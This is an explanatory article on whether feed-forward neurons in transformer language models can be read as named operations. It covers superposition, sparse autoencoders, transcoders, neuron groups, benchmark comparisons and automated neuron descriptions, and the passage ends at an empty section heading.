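# Whether feed-forward neurons in language models can be read as named operations

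## What a feed-forward neuron does and what it means to name one

A feed-forward neuron is a small computing unit in a large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward blocks, where these neurons are found, process each position separately. The feed-forward blocks contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 36,864 of these neurons, and newer models have far more.

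Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, have long wanted to name these neurons. Some seem easy to name, such as one that fires on the word "weather" in its various spellings. Others fire on several sorts of text with nothing obvious in common. The word "name" is also ambiguous. A name may describe when a neuron fires, what it does to the prediction, or how it combines the information it receives, and telling these apart requires some arithmetic.

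### From text to a prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Each block reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it computes nothing itself and layers communicate only through it.

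After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by the output vocabulary matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a logit, that token's score as a candidate for the next position. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Most models also rescale the vector to a standard size before it enters each block. Interpretability formulas often omit this step because, apart from one scale factor that varies with the input, it merges into the neighbouring weights.

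### The arithmetic of one neuron

A feed-forward block, also called an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), is a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) cᵢ

Here x is the residual stream at one position, and wᵢ is a vector belonging to neuron i, with as many entries as x. The dot product wᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points in the direction of wᵢ. The activation function φ converts this number into the neuron's activation. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The vector cᵢ also has as many entries as x, and the block adds it to the stream in proportion to the activation. Some models also add a constant, the bias, to the dot product before applying φ.

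The vector wᵢ is the neuron's read vector and cᵢ is its write vector. Both stay fixed once training ends, and only the activation changes from text to text. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines a neuron as this pair of weight vectors. For a stream of width d, a block usually has 4d neurons, so the read and write vectors contain 8d² parameters per layer, compared with 4d² for attention. This is how Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, calculate that feed-forward neurons hold two thirds of a layer's parameters.

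A toy example with a three-entry vector shows how a neuron's input affects the output probabilities. Let x = (2, 0.5, 1), and take a ReLU neuron with w = (1, −2, 0.5) and c = (0, 0.4, −0.2). The dot product is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. ReLU leaves it at 1.5, so the neuron adds 1.5 × c = (0, 0.6, −0.3) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1.1, 0.7). Suppose no further blocks follow and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "than" with the row (0.5, 2, −1) and "of" with the row (1, 0, 1). The neuron raises the logit for "than" from 1 to 2.5 and lowers the logit for "of" from 3 to 2.7, so the probability of "than" rises from about 12% to 45%. If the second entry of x had been 2 instead of 0.5, the dot product would have been −1.5, ReLU would have set it to zero, and the neuron would have added nothing.

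Most recent open models use a gated neuron, which has two read vectors, g and u:

silu(g · x) (u · x) c

The function silu, also called Swish, is another smooth variant of ReLU. It multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. The neuron takes two readings of the stream, g · x and u · x, and its activation is silu(g · x) times u · x. If g · x = 1.5 and u · x = 2, silu(1.5) is about 1.23 and the activation is about 2.45. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −2.45 and the neuron subtracts a multiple of its write vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same gated neuron can strongly add or subtract its write vector depending on the context. A name for the neuron therefore has to describe both readings and the sign of the activation.

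The gated form became popular because it improves performance. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several versions at equal parameter count, reducing the hidden units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the third weight matrix. SwiGLU, the version with silu, had a prediction error on held-out text (log-perplexity) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now standard in many open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Google's Gemma uses GeGLU, which replaces silu with GELU.

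### Why single neurons are a natural unit

The activation function gives a reason to name single neurons that does not apply to single entries of the residual stream, such as the 200th. If we rotate the residual stream, and rotate everything that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, every activation and every logit stays the same, because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged. The 200th entry now holds a different number without any effect on the model's output, so nothing in the architecture gives that entry a meaning of its own.

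The same manoeuvre fails inside the feed-forward block because φ acts on each neuron separately. If two ReLU neurons have dot products (1, −1), ReLU turns the pair into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The two results differ, so the layer's computation depends on its axes. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with individual axes. By their account, tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis, and the residual stream does not.

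The contrast is less sharp in trained models. Some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, and Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each parameter's updates separately. Still, the choice of axes matters a good deal in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is fixed at its average. Sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the outputs of the same blocks, where the write vectors have already mixed the neurons together. The team hypothesizes that the privileged basis accounts for the gap.

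None of this guarantees that a neuron has one meaning. Elhage and colleagues saw good theoretical reasons to be optimistic about interpreting MLP neurons but had little success. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

### The input side, the output side and three ways to measure

A neuron's detect signature is the set of contexts or tokens on which it fires, and its promote signature is the set of output tokens whose scores its write vector raises. The two need not match. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron in the fifth layer of OPT-66b, an open model with 66 billion parameters, that detects "weather", with or without a capital letter. Its write vector raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". This makes sense because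 "weather" is often followed by "patterns" but rarely repeated. The label "weather neuron" therefore describes only what the neuron detects.

The practice of interpreting a neuron by both its read vector and its write vector goes back to Geva and colleagues, who treated the feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. Each read vector is a key that matches patterns in the text, and each write vector is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum.

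Researchers commonly obtain a promote signature with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the output vocabulary matrix as though the vector were the final state of the stream. For the toy neuron above, the lens gives the write vector a score of +1.0 for "than" and −0.2 for "of". The method assumes that inner layers use the same coordinates as the last layer, but often they do not. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens yields no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. That paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer. An unreadable promote signature in a middle layer may therefore be a fault of the lens.

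Direct logit attribution also uses the neuron's activation. It splits a token's final logit into the amounts that each component contributed directly. The toy neuron's share of the logit for "than" is its activation times its lens score, 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, which matches the step-by-step calculation. In a real model, each share is also multiplied by the final rescaling factor, fixed at its value for that input. The split is exact, and shares can be negative. It leaves out a neuron's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers. The direct share is a neuron's whole effect only in the last feed-forward block, apart from its effect on the final rescaling.

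In ablation, the researcher replaces a neuron's activation in the running model with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on another input, and records how the prediction changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can put the network in a state that it never reaches in normal use. Ablation also includes indirect effects, so its results can differ widely from attribution. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest attributed shares from a model of GPT-2 small's size. The target token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of those shares, because the remaining components responded to the removal and made up the rest. A large attributed share therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on that neuron to the same degree.

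### Four claims about a named neuron

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: cutting it into components, describing what each component does, and checking the descriptions. Within the descriptions, their review treats the causes of a component's activation separately from its downstream effects. For feed-forward neurons it helps to go further and distinguish four claims, each stronger than the one before:

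1. The neuron has a label, meaning that a short description fits the texts on which it fires.
2. The label holds on the input and the output side, so that it covers what the neuron promotes as well as what it detects.
3. The neuron computes a stated operation on named operands, for example "A and not B", where A and B are features that one can describe.
4. Several such operations compose into a prediction, by feeding one another or by adding up, in a way that one can state and test.

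Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a label for what activates a neuron may not tell us what the neuron outputs. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, too many for a single label. The researchers then compared the token that each write vector favoured most with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers, and agreement reached 3.5 percent in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004 percent), and the test is harsh because it compares a single token with a single example and relies on the logit lens in layers where the lens is weak. But the gap between interpretable inputs and interpretable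 outputs also appears under better conditions. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with an explicit pressure towards clean detectors and read it through a lens fitted to each layer. Most feed-forward operands responded selectively, but only about half decoded to a recognisable category of words.

A label that fits both sides still leaves the operation unknown. Take two features, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1), and three ReLU neurons that read them:

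| A | B | ReLU(A + B − 1) | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The left-hand neuron computes "A and B". The middle one fires on "A or B", though more strongly when both are present. The texts that activate these two neurons most all contain both features, so someone who labels neurons from their top examples would give them the same name. Telling them apart requires texts that contain only one of the features. The right-hand neuron computes "A and not B". Its top examples all contain A and none contain B, so they don't show that B affects the neuron.

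A monosemantic neuron responds to one describable feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. These terms dominate the literature, but they do not settle whether a neuron is a named operation, because they describe the operands rather than the rule that combines them. One can know the rule without having names for the operands. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built feed-forward units that compute A × B or A × (1 − B), with A and B confined to the range from 0 to 1. The rule is known because Oskin designed it, and it reads as "A and B" or "A and not B". The operands were still mostly polysemantic, apart from a small subset that a person could read directly. In ordinary models, researchers often have a plausible label for a neuron but no account of the rule behind it.

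A prediction rarely depends on one neuron, so explaining how neurons combine is a separate task from naming them. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. Neurons also affect one another across layers. When neuron i fires with activation aᵢ, it shifts the dot product of a later neuron j by aᵢ (wⱼ · cᵢ), ignoring rescaling and the responses of the layers in between. A list of neuron names leaves out these interactions, so a claim about composition has to state them and pass a test on the running model. For example, on questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that represented the separate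 steps, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

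## Why one neuron can carry several meanings

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Language models contain many such neurons, and the leading explanation for them is superposition. Text has a huge number of features that could help a prediction, but almost all of them are absent from any given passage. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that there are far more features than neurons, but that the number of features active at any moment is far smaller than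 the number of neurons.

### Storing three features in two dimensions

To see when a network would share its dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones on artificial data. Each network receives a list x of feature values. A value is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

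h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction the network uses both to store feature i and to read it back. Training penalises the squared difference between x′ and x, with a larger penalty for features the researchers marked as important. Given 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. A network without the final ReLU never stored extra features this way.

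Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why sharing can reduce error in the smallest case, where two features share one number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both are present and cancel out. The average squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores f₁ perfectly and drops f₂. Sharing therefore reduces the error fiftyfold when each feature is present 1 percent of the time, but increases it when each is present more than half the time.

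Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart, for example w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up part of the others. With every feature either 0 or 1 and no bias, the results are:

| Features present | Stored vector h | Readings along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
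|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, it is recovered exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, so h is the same as if none were present, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Rearranging the directions would not remove the interference, because for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over ordered pairs, total at least d(d − m)/m. Here that minimum is 1.5, which the triangle meets exactly, with six ordered pairs at 0.25 each.

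### Which neurons superposition leaves clean

The vector h in this model has no activation function, so its axes are arbitrary and it has no neurons in the sense used here. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. In one experiment, the network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. If each neuron served only one feature, each feature would need two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

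When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When features were very sparse, neurons represented mixtures of them, and the network still approximated the absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons represented a single feature and some were highly polysemantic. The single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features. If large models behave the same way, the neurons for common and useful features should be the easiest to name, while rare features should share neurons.

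Many of the mixed neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its primary feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that this matches earlier observations of language models, where a neuron that looks interpretable from its top examples often responds to other things at lower activations. A label based on the top examples would then describe the primary feature correctly but miss the secondary ones.

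There is less direct evidence of superposition in language models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on Pythia, a family of open language models. In the early layers, single neurons responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. This pattern is what we would expect from superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

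### Other causes of mixed neurons

Neurons can also come to represent several features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes place two features closest to the same neuron, and training with noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. As a rough estimate, if each of 1,000 features settled at random on one of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small block, about 163 pairs would share a neuron.

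Superposition and accidental sharing make different predictions. Under superposition, which neurons carry a single meaning should depend on how important and frequent the features are. Which features share a neuron should also depend on the correlations between them, since features that interfered in the toy models tended to be ones that rarely occur together. Retraining a model from a new random start should therefore reproduce some of the same groupings. If sharing is accidental, the groupings should change with each retraining, and important features should be about as likely to share as minor ones. Spare neurons should remove the pressure behind superposition but would not prevent all accidental sharing.

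A third possibility is that the features are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap and no information is lost. If so, every neuron involved should respond to more than one feature, and a single rotation of the activations should separate all the features. The activation function makes such a rotation less likely in a feed-forward layer than in the residual stream, but does not rule it out.

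Some of the apparent mixing may come from how models process words or how researchers measure neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) suggests that splitting words into fragments contributes, because the same fragment appears in unrelated words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may share a word form. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money could simply be detecting the word. In GPT-2, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared the 30 percent of neurons most active on positive IMDB film reviews with the 30 percent most active on negative ones, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60 percent. However, two random sets of that size would overlap by 30 percent, and positive and negative reviews have much in common, so this result is weak evidence that the neurons carry unrelated meanings.

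All of these causes could operate in the same model. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network.

### Replacing neurons with learned units

If a model stores its features as overlapping directions, one response is to look for the directions instead of naming neurons. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes an activation vector h from the model and computes

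z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

where σ is ReLU or a similar function. The entries of z are called latents, and there are usually many times more of them than entries in h. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most latents at zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature direction. In the triangle example, an SAE whose rows of U and columns of D are w₁, w₂ and w₃ restores a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it finds the right two latents but returns a vector of half the correct length.

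Researchers have built very large SAEs, including one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million are ever active. These numbers are design choices and do not count the features in the model. (Other researchers change the architecture itself so that fewer features share a neuron.)

A transcoder is a similar network that reads a feed-forward block's input and predicts the block's output, so each latent has a read vector and a write vector, like a neuron. Latents in different layers therefore affect one another by the same formula as neurons, and the dot product in that formula can be computed once for all texts. With SAEs, the path through a feed-forward block crosses the block's own activation functions, so its strength changes with the input. A transcoder differs from the block's ordinary neurons in having more units, few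 of which are active at once.

It is unclear whether transcoders describe models better than SAEs do. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Dunefsky and colleagues in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. They also cite results from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, in which transcoders did worse than SAEs at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B. Each team may have tuned its own method more carefully.

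### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, keep the model's neurons and look for groups that fire together. They record the activations of a feed-forward layer on many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z contains one group's weights for all the neurons, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. The matrix Y records how strongly each group contributes at each token. Its entries cannot be negative, so groups can only add to one another. This technique is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. Multiplying a group's weights by the neurons' write vectors gives the direction the group adds to the residual stream.

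To test the groups, Shafran and colleagues had a language model label each one from its top examples, then write new sentences that either fit the label or were neutral. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, more than 75 percent of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This is a weak test, because any positive difference counts. The groups scored about as well as public SAEs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

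The researchers tested the groups' causal effects by steering. They amplified a group while the model continued the words "I think that", and another language model rated the text for fluency and for the intended concept. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the groups scored higher than the SAEs at every layer tested, and they often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples of the concept. The comparison used 100 groups per layer and a random sample of 100 latents from each public SAE. The method has been tried only with fewer than 500 groups, so it isn't known whether the advantage would last at the scale of a large SAE.

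An experiment on weekdays in GPT-2 Large shows how groups share neurons. Amplifying the neurons common to all seven weekday groups raised the logits of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in one day's group raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. A neuron shared by all seven groups would look mixed to someone expecting a neuron for Monday, but it has a reasonable name at a more general level. Some of what looks like polysemanticity therefore need not involve unrelated features.

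### What learned units cost

SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained. The three large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents misses about 31 percent and one with a million misses about 22 percent. Extrapolating the formula suggests that adding latents would never bring the share below about 19 percent. Variance is also a poor measure of importance. Braun and colleagues found an SAE that used 593 latents to represent a direction with almost no effect on the model's output after the first token.

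A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The narrower latents might correspond to finer features in the model, but the training objective can also cause splitting when no finer features exist. Makelov and colleagues generated data with exactly two features in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the usual objective than the best SAE with two latents.

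Feature absorption is more troubling for anyone who wants to read off operations. Chanin and colleagues studied a general feature A that is always present when a narrower feature B is, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". An SAE with one latent for each feature would need to activate both on the word "short". It can activate only one if the A latent switches off there and the B latent writes both directions. This lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse. The A latent now computes ReLU(A − B), which is the "A and not B" neuron of the previous section. Someone who took the latent for part of the model would wrongly attribute this exception to the model, when the SAE's training introduced it.

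Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a latent specific to "short" activated instead. Setting that latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent changed it by more than 0.5. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent. Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that trains smaller SAEs nested inside a larger one, cut the rate from 49 to 5 percent in one comparison.

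SAEs can also produce mixed units. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes both splitting and hedging (the merging of several features into one latent) to features that often occur together. Its theory predicts both faults even in small SAEs, whereas earlier work expected splitting only in large ones.

An SAE is therefore a second model that needs its own validation, and the usual scores are not enough. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions, while a third type recovered nearly all of them. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so this check isn't possible there. The same team also trained SAEs with some of their directions frozen at, or held close to, random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73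 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. However, trained SAEs clearly outperformed one with frozen directions on a different causal test, which used a well-studied task in GPT-2 small.

### Direct comparisons

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether SAE latents isolate the variables in a computation better than the model's raw activations do. One task is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether a one is carried. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which carries a one, and on 30 + 47, which doesn't. They then copy the units that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. If they have chosen the right units, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer. The other task below uses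 easy multiple-choice science questions, and its variables are the position of the correct choice and the answer letter.

| Units | Gemma 2 2B: answer | Gemma 2 2B: position | Gemma 2 2B: carry | Llama 3.1 8B: answer | Llama 3.1 8B: position | Llama 3.1 8B: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
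| SAE latents | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Directions trained for the variable | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |

The main figures are averages over layers, and the bracketed figures are from the best layer. For the upper three rows, the researchers trained a mask to select the useful units. SAE latents averaged lower than raw coordinates in all six columns, though by only one point for the carry in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector. In these tasks the coordinates came from the residual stream, so the result is evidence against SAEs but doesn't show that feed-forward neurons are good units.

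Methods rank differently on other benchmarks. SAEBench, a 2025 comparison of more than 200 SAEs, found them better than neurons at detecting named concepts with a few units and at matching automatically written descriptions. But when Chanin audited SAEBench's reliability in 2026, only 7 of 34 versions of its measures distinguished SAE variants from random variation in one set of repeated runs. Wu and colleagues separately found SAEs uncompetitive with simpler methods, such as prompting, on steering and concept detection. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from feed-forward neurons were about as sparse as those built from SAE latents. The case for abandoning neurons is therefore weaker than the theory of superposition might suggest.

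### Mixed inputs and readable rules

Superposition makes it harder to identify a neuron's operands from its weights. If features overlap, the measured connection between two of them includes small contributions from every other feature that overlaps with them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these contributions interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to explaining a model beyond single examples. For one feature in a small language model, some interference weights were as large as some real connections, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two.

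The rule that combines the operands can still be simple. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer in which each neuron adds up a random selection of features, each 0 or 1, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. A neuron connected to A, B, C and D fires exactly when at least two of the four are present. Its top examples might include some texts with A and B and others with C and D, so a person labelling it would call it polysemantic despite this simple rule. The layer represents "A and B" by the average output of all the neurons connected to both.

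Training can also produce readable rules among mixed neurons. In the absolute-value network, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that took one feature, a, with a weight such as 2 and another, b, with a weight such as −0.5, and wrote to the outputs for a and b with weights of 0.5 and 2. When b is −1, the activation is 0.5, and the neuron correctly adds 1 to b's output and only 0.25 to a's. When a is 1, the activation is 2, and the neuron correctly adds 1 to a's output but also adds 4 to b's. A second neuron prevents this error by subtracting heavily from b's output when a is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. The first neuron mixes two features, but the pair follows a rule close to "b and not a". A neuron's operands may be mixed because of superposition, but the rule that combines them may still be readable.

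## What neurons respond to in text

The oldest way to name a neuron is to run the model over a large body of text, pick out the passages where the neuron fires most strongly, and look for what they share. Whatever they share becomes the neuron's proposed detect signature. Geva and colleagues had people do this for 160 neurons, but doing it by hand is far too slow for a whole model, so since 2023 researchers have used one language model to describe the neurons of another.

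### Automated descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. Take the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations. Show GPT-4 each token next to its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
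3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some new excerpts, and have it predict the activation at each token. In this role GPT-4 is called the simulator.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 10, 0, 5) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). The correlation is 0.875, even though the description missed one of the neuron's two responses. High scores therefore depend mostly on predicting the strongest activations.

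Most descriptions scored far lower than this, and the average score was 0.151. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and described most of them as "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total. Some of the low scores arose because GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

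A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 failed to find it, or that the simulator failed to apply it. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, tried five ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4 and used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Random neurons scored about 0.12 with all five. Neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original work averaged about 0.23. Neurons selected for high scores are likely to score somewhat lower when measured again, but the weaker simulator probably contributed to the drop too. Five of the researchers compared GPT-4's descriptions of such neurons with the recorded activations and rated the descriptions above 4 out of 5 on average. People can evidently find a description convincing even when a simulator predicts poorly from it.

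*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, extended the method to all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Because these neurons are gated, the team described their positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's highest activations came from texts about the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and its lowest from texts about the Pacific Northwest. A description based only on the highest activations would have missed the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest texts.

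The team's main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions for each neuron and keep the one that scored best. For one neuron, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The explainer received the same kind of evidence each time, so a single attempt can make a neuron seem much harder to describe than it is.

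Choi and colleagues also trained their own simulator because prompting a large model was too slow. On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise them after seeing the score. With an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34 respectively. The choice of simulator therefore affected the scores much more than whether a person or a machine wrote the descriptions. For the same reason, the rise from 0.151 to 0.61 is weak evidence that Llama's neurons are cleaner than GPT-2 XL's. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator may have learned links between descriptions and activations that a human reader would not recognise. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise the same problem for simulator scores in general, because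 a high score may come from a good description or from the simulator's skill at matching patterns.

### Starting from the concept

Sparse probing starts with a chosen concept and looks for the neurons that respond to it. The researcher collects texts labelled for some property, such as whether they are in French, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations of at most k neurons. If the classifier is accurate with k = 1, a single neuron separates the two groups of texts. Accuracy that keeps improving as k grows shows that several neurons hold information about the property.

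Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found the mixed compound-word neurons in Pythia, used this method on more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, sparse combinations of neurons represented many features. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, including the language of the text. Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, though not every feature followed this trend.

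A successful probe shows that a neuron distinguishes the labelled texts, but the neuron may also respond to other text. A neuron that separates French from English might fire equally strongly on Spanish, and a dataset without Spanish would not reveal this. Sparse probing doesn't need a language model to write a description, but it depends just as heavily on the researcher's choice of text.

### When the text changes

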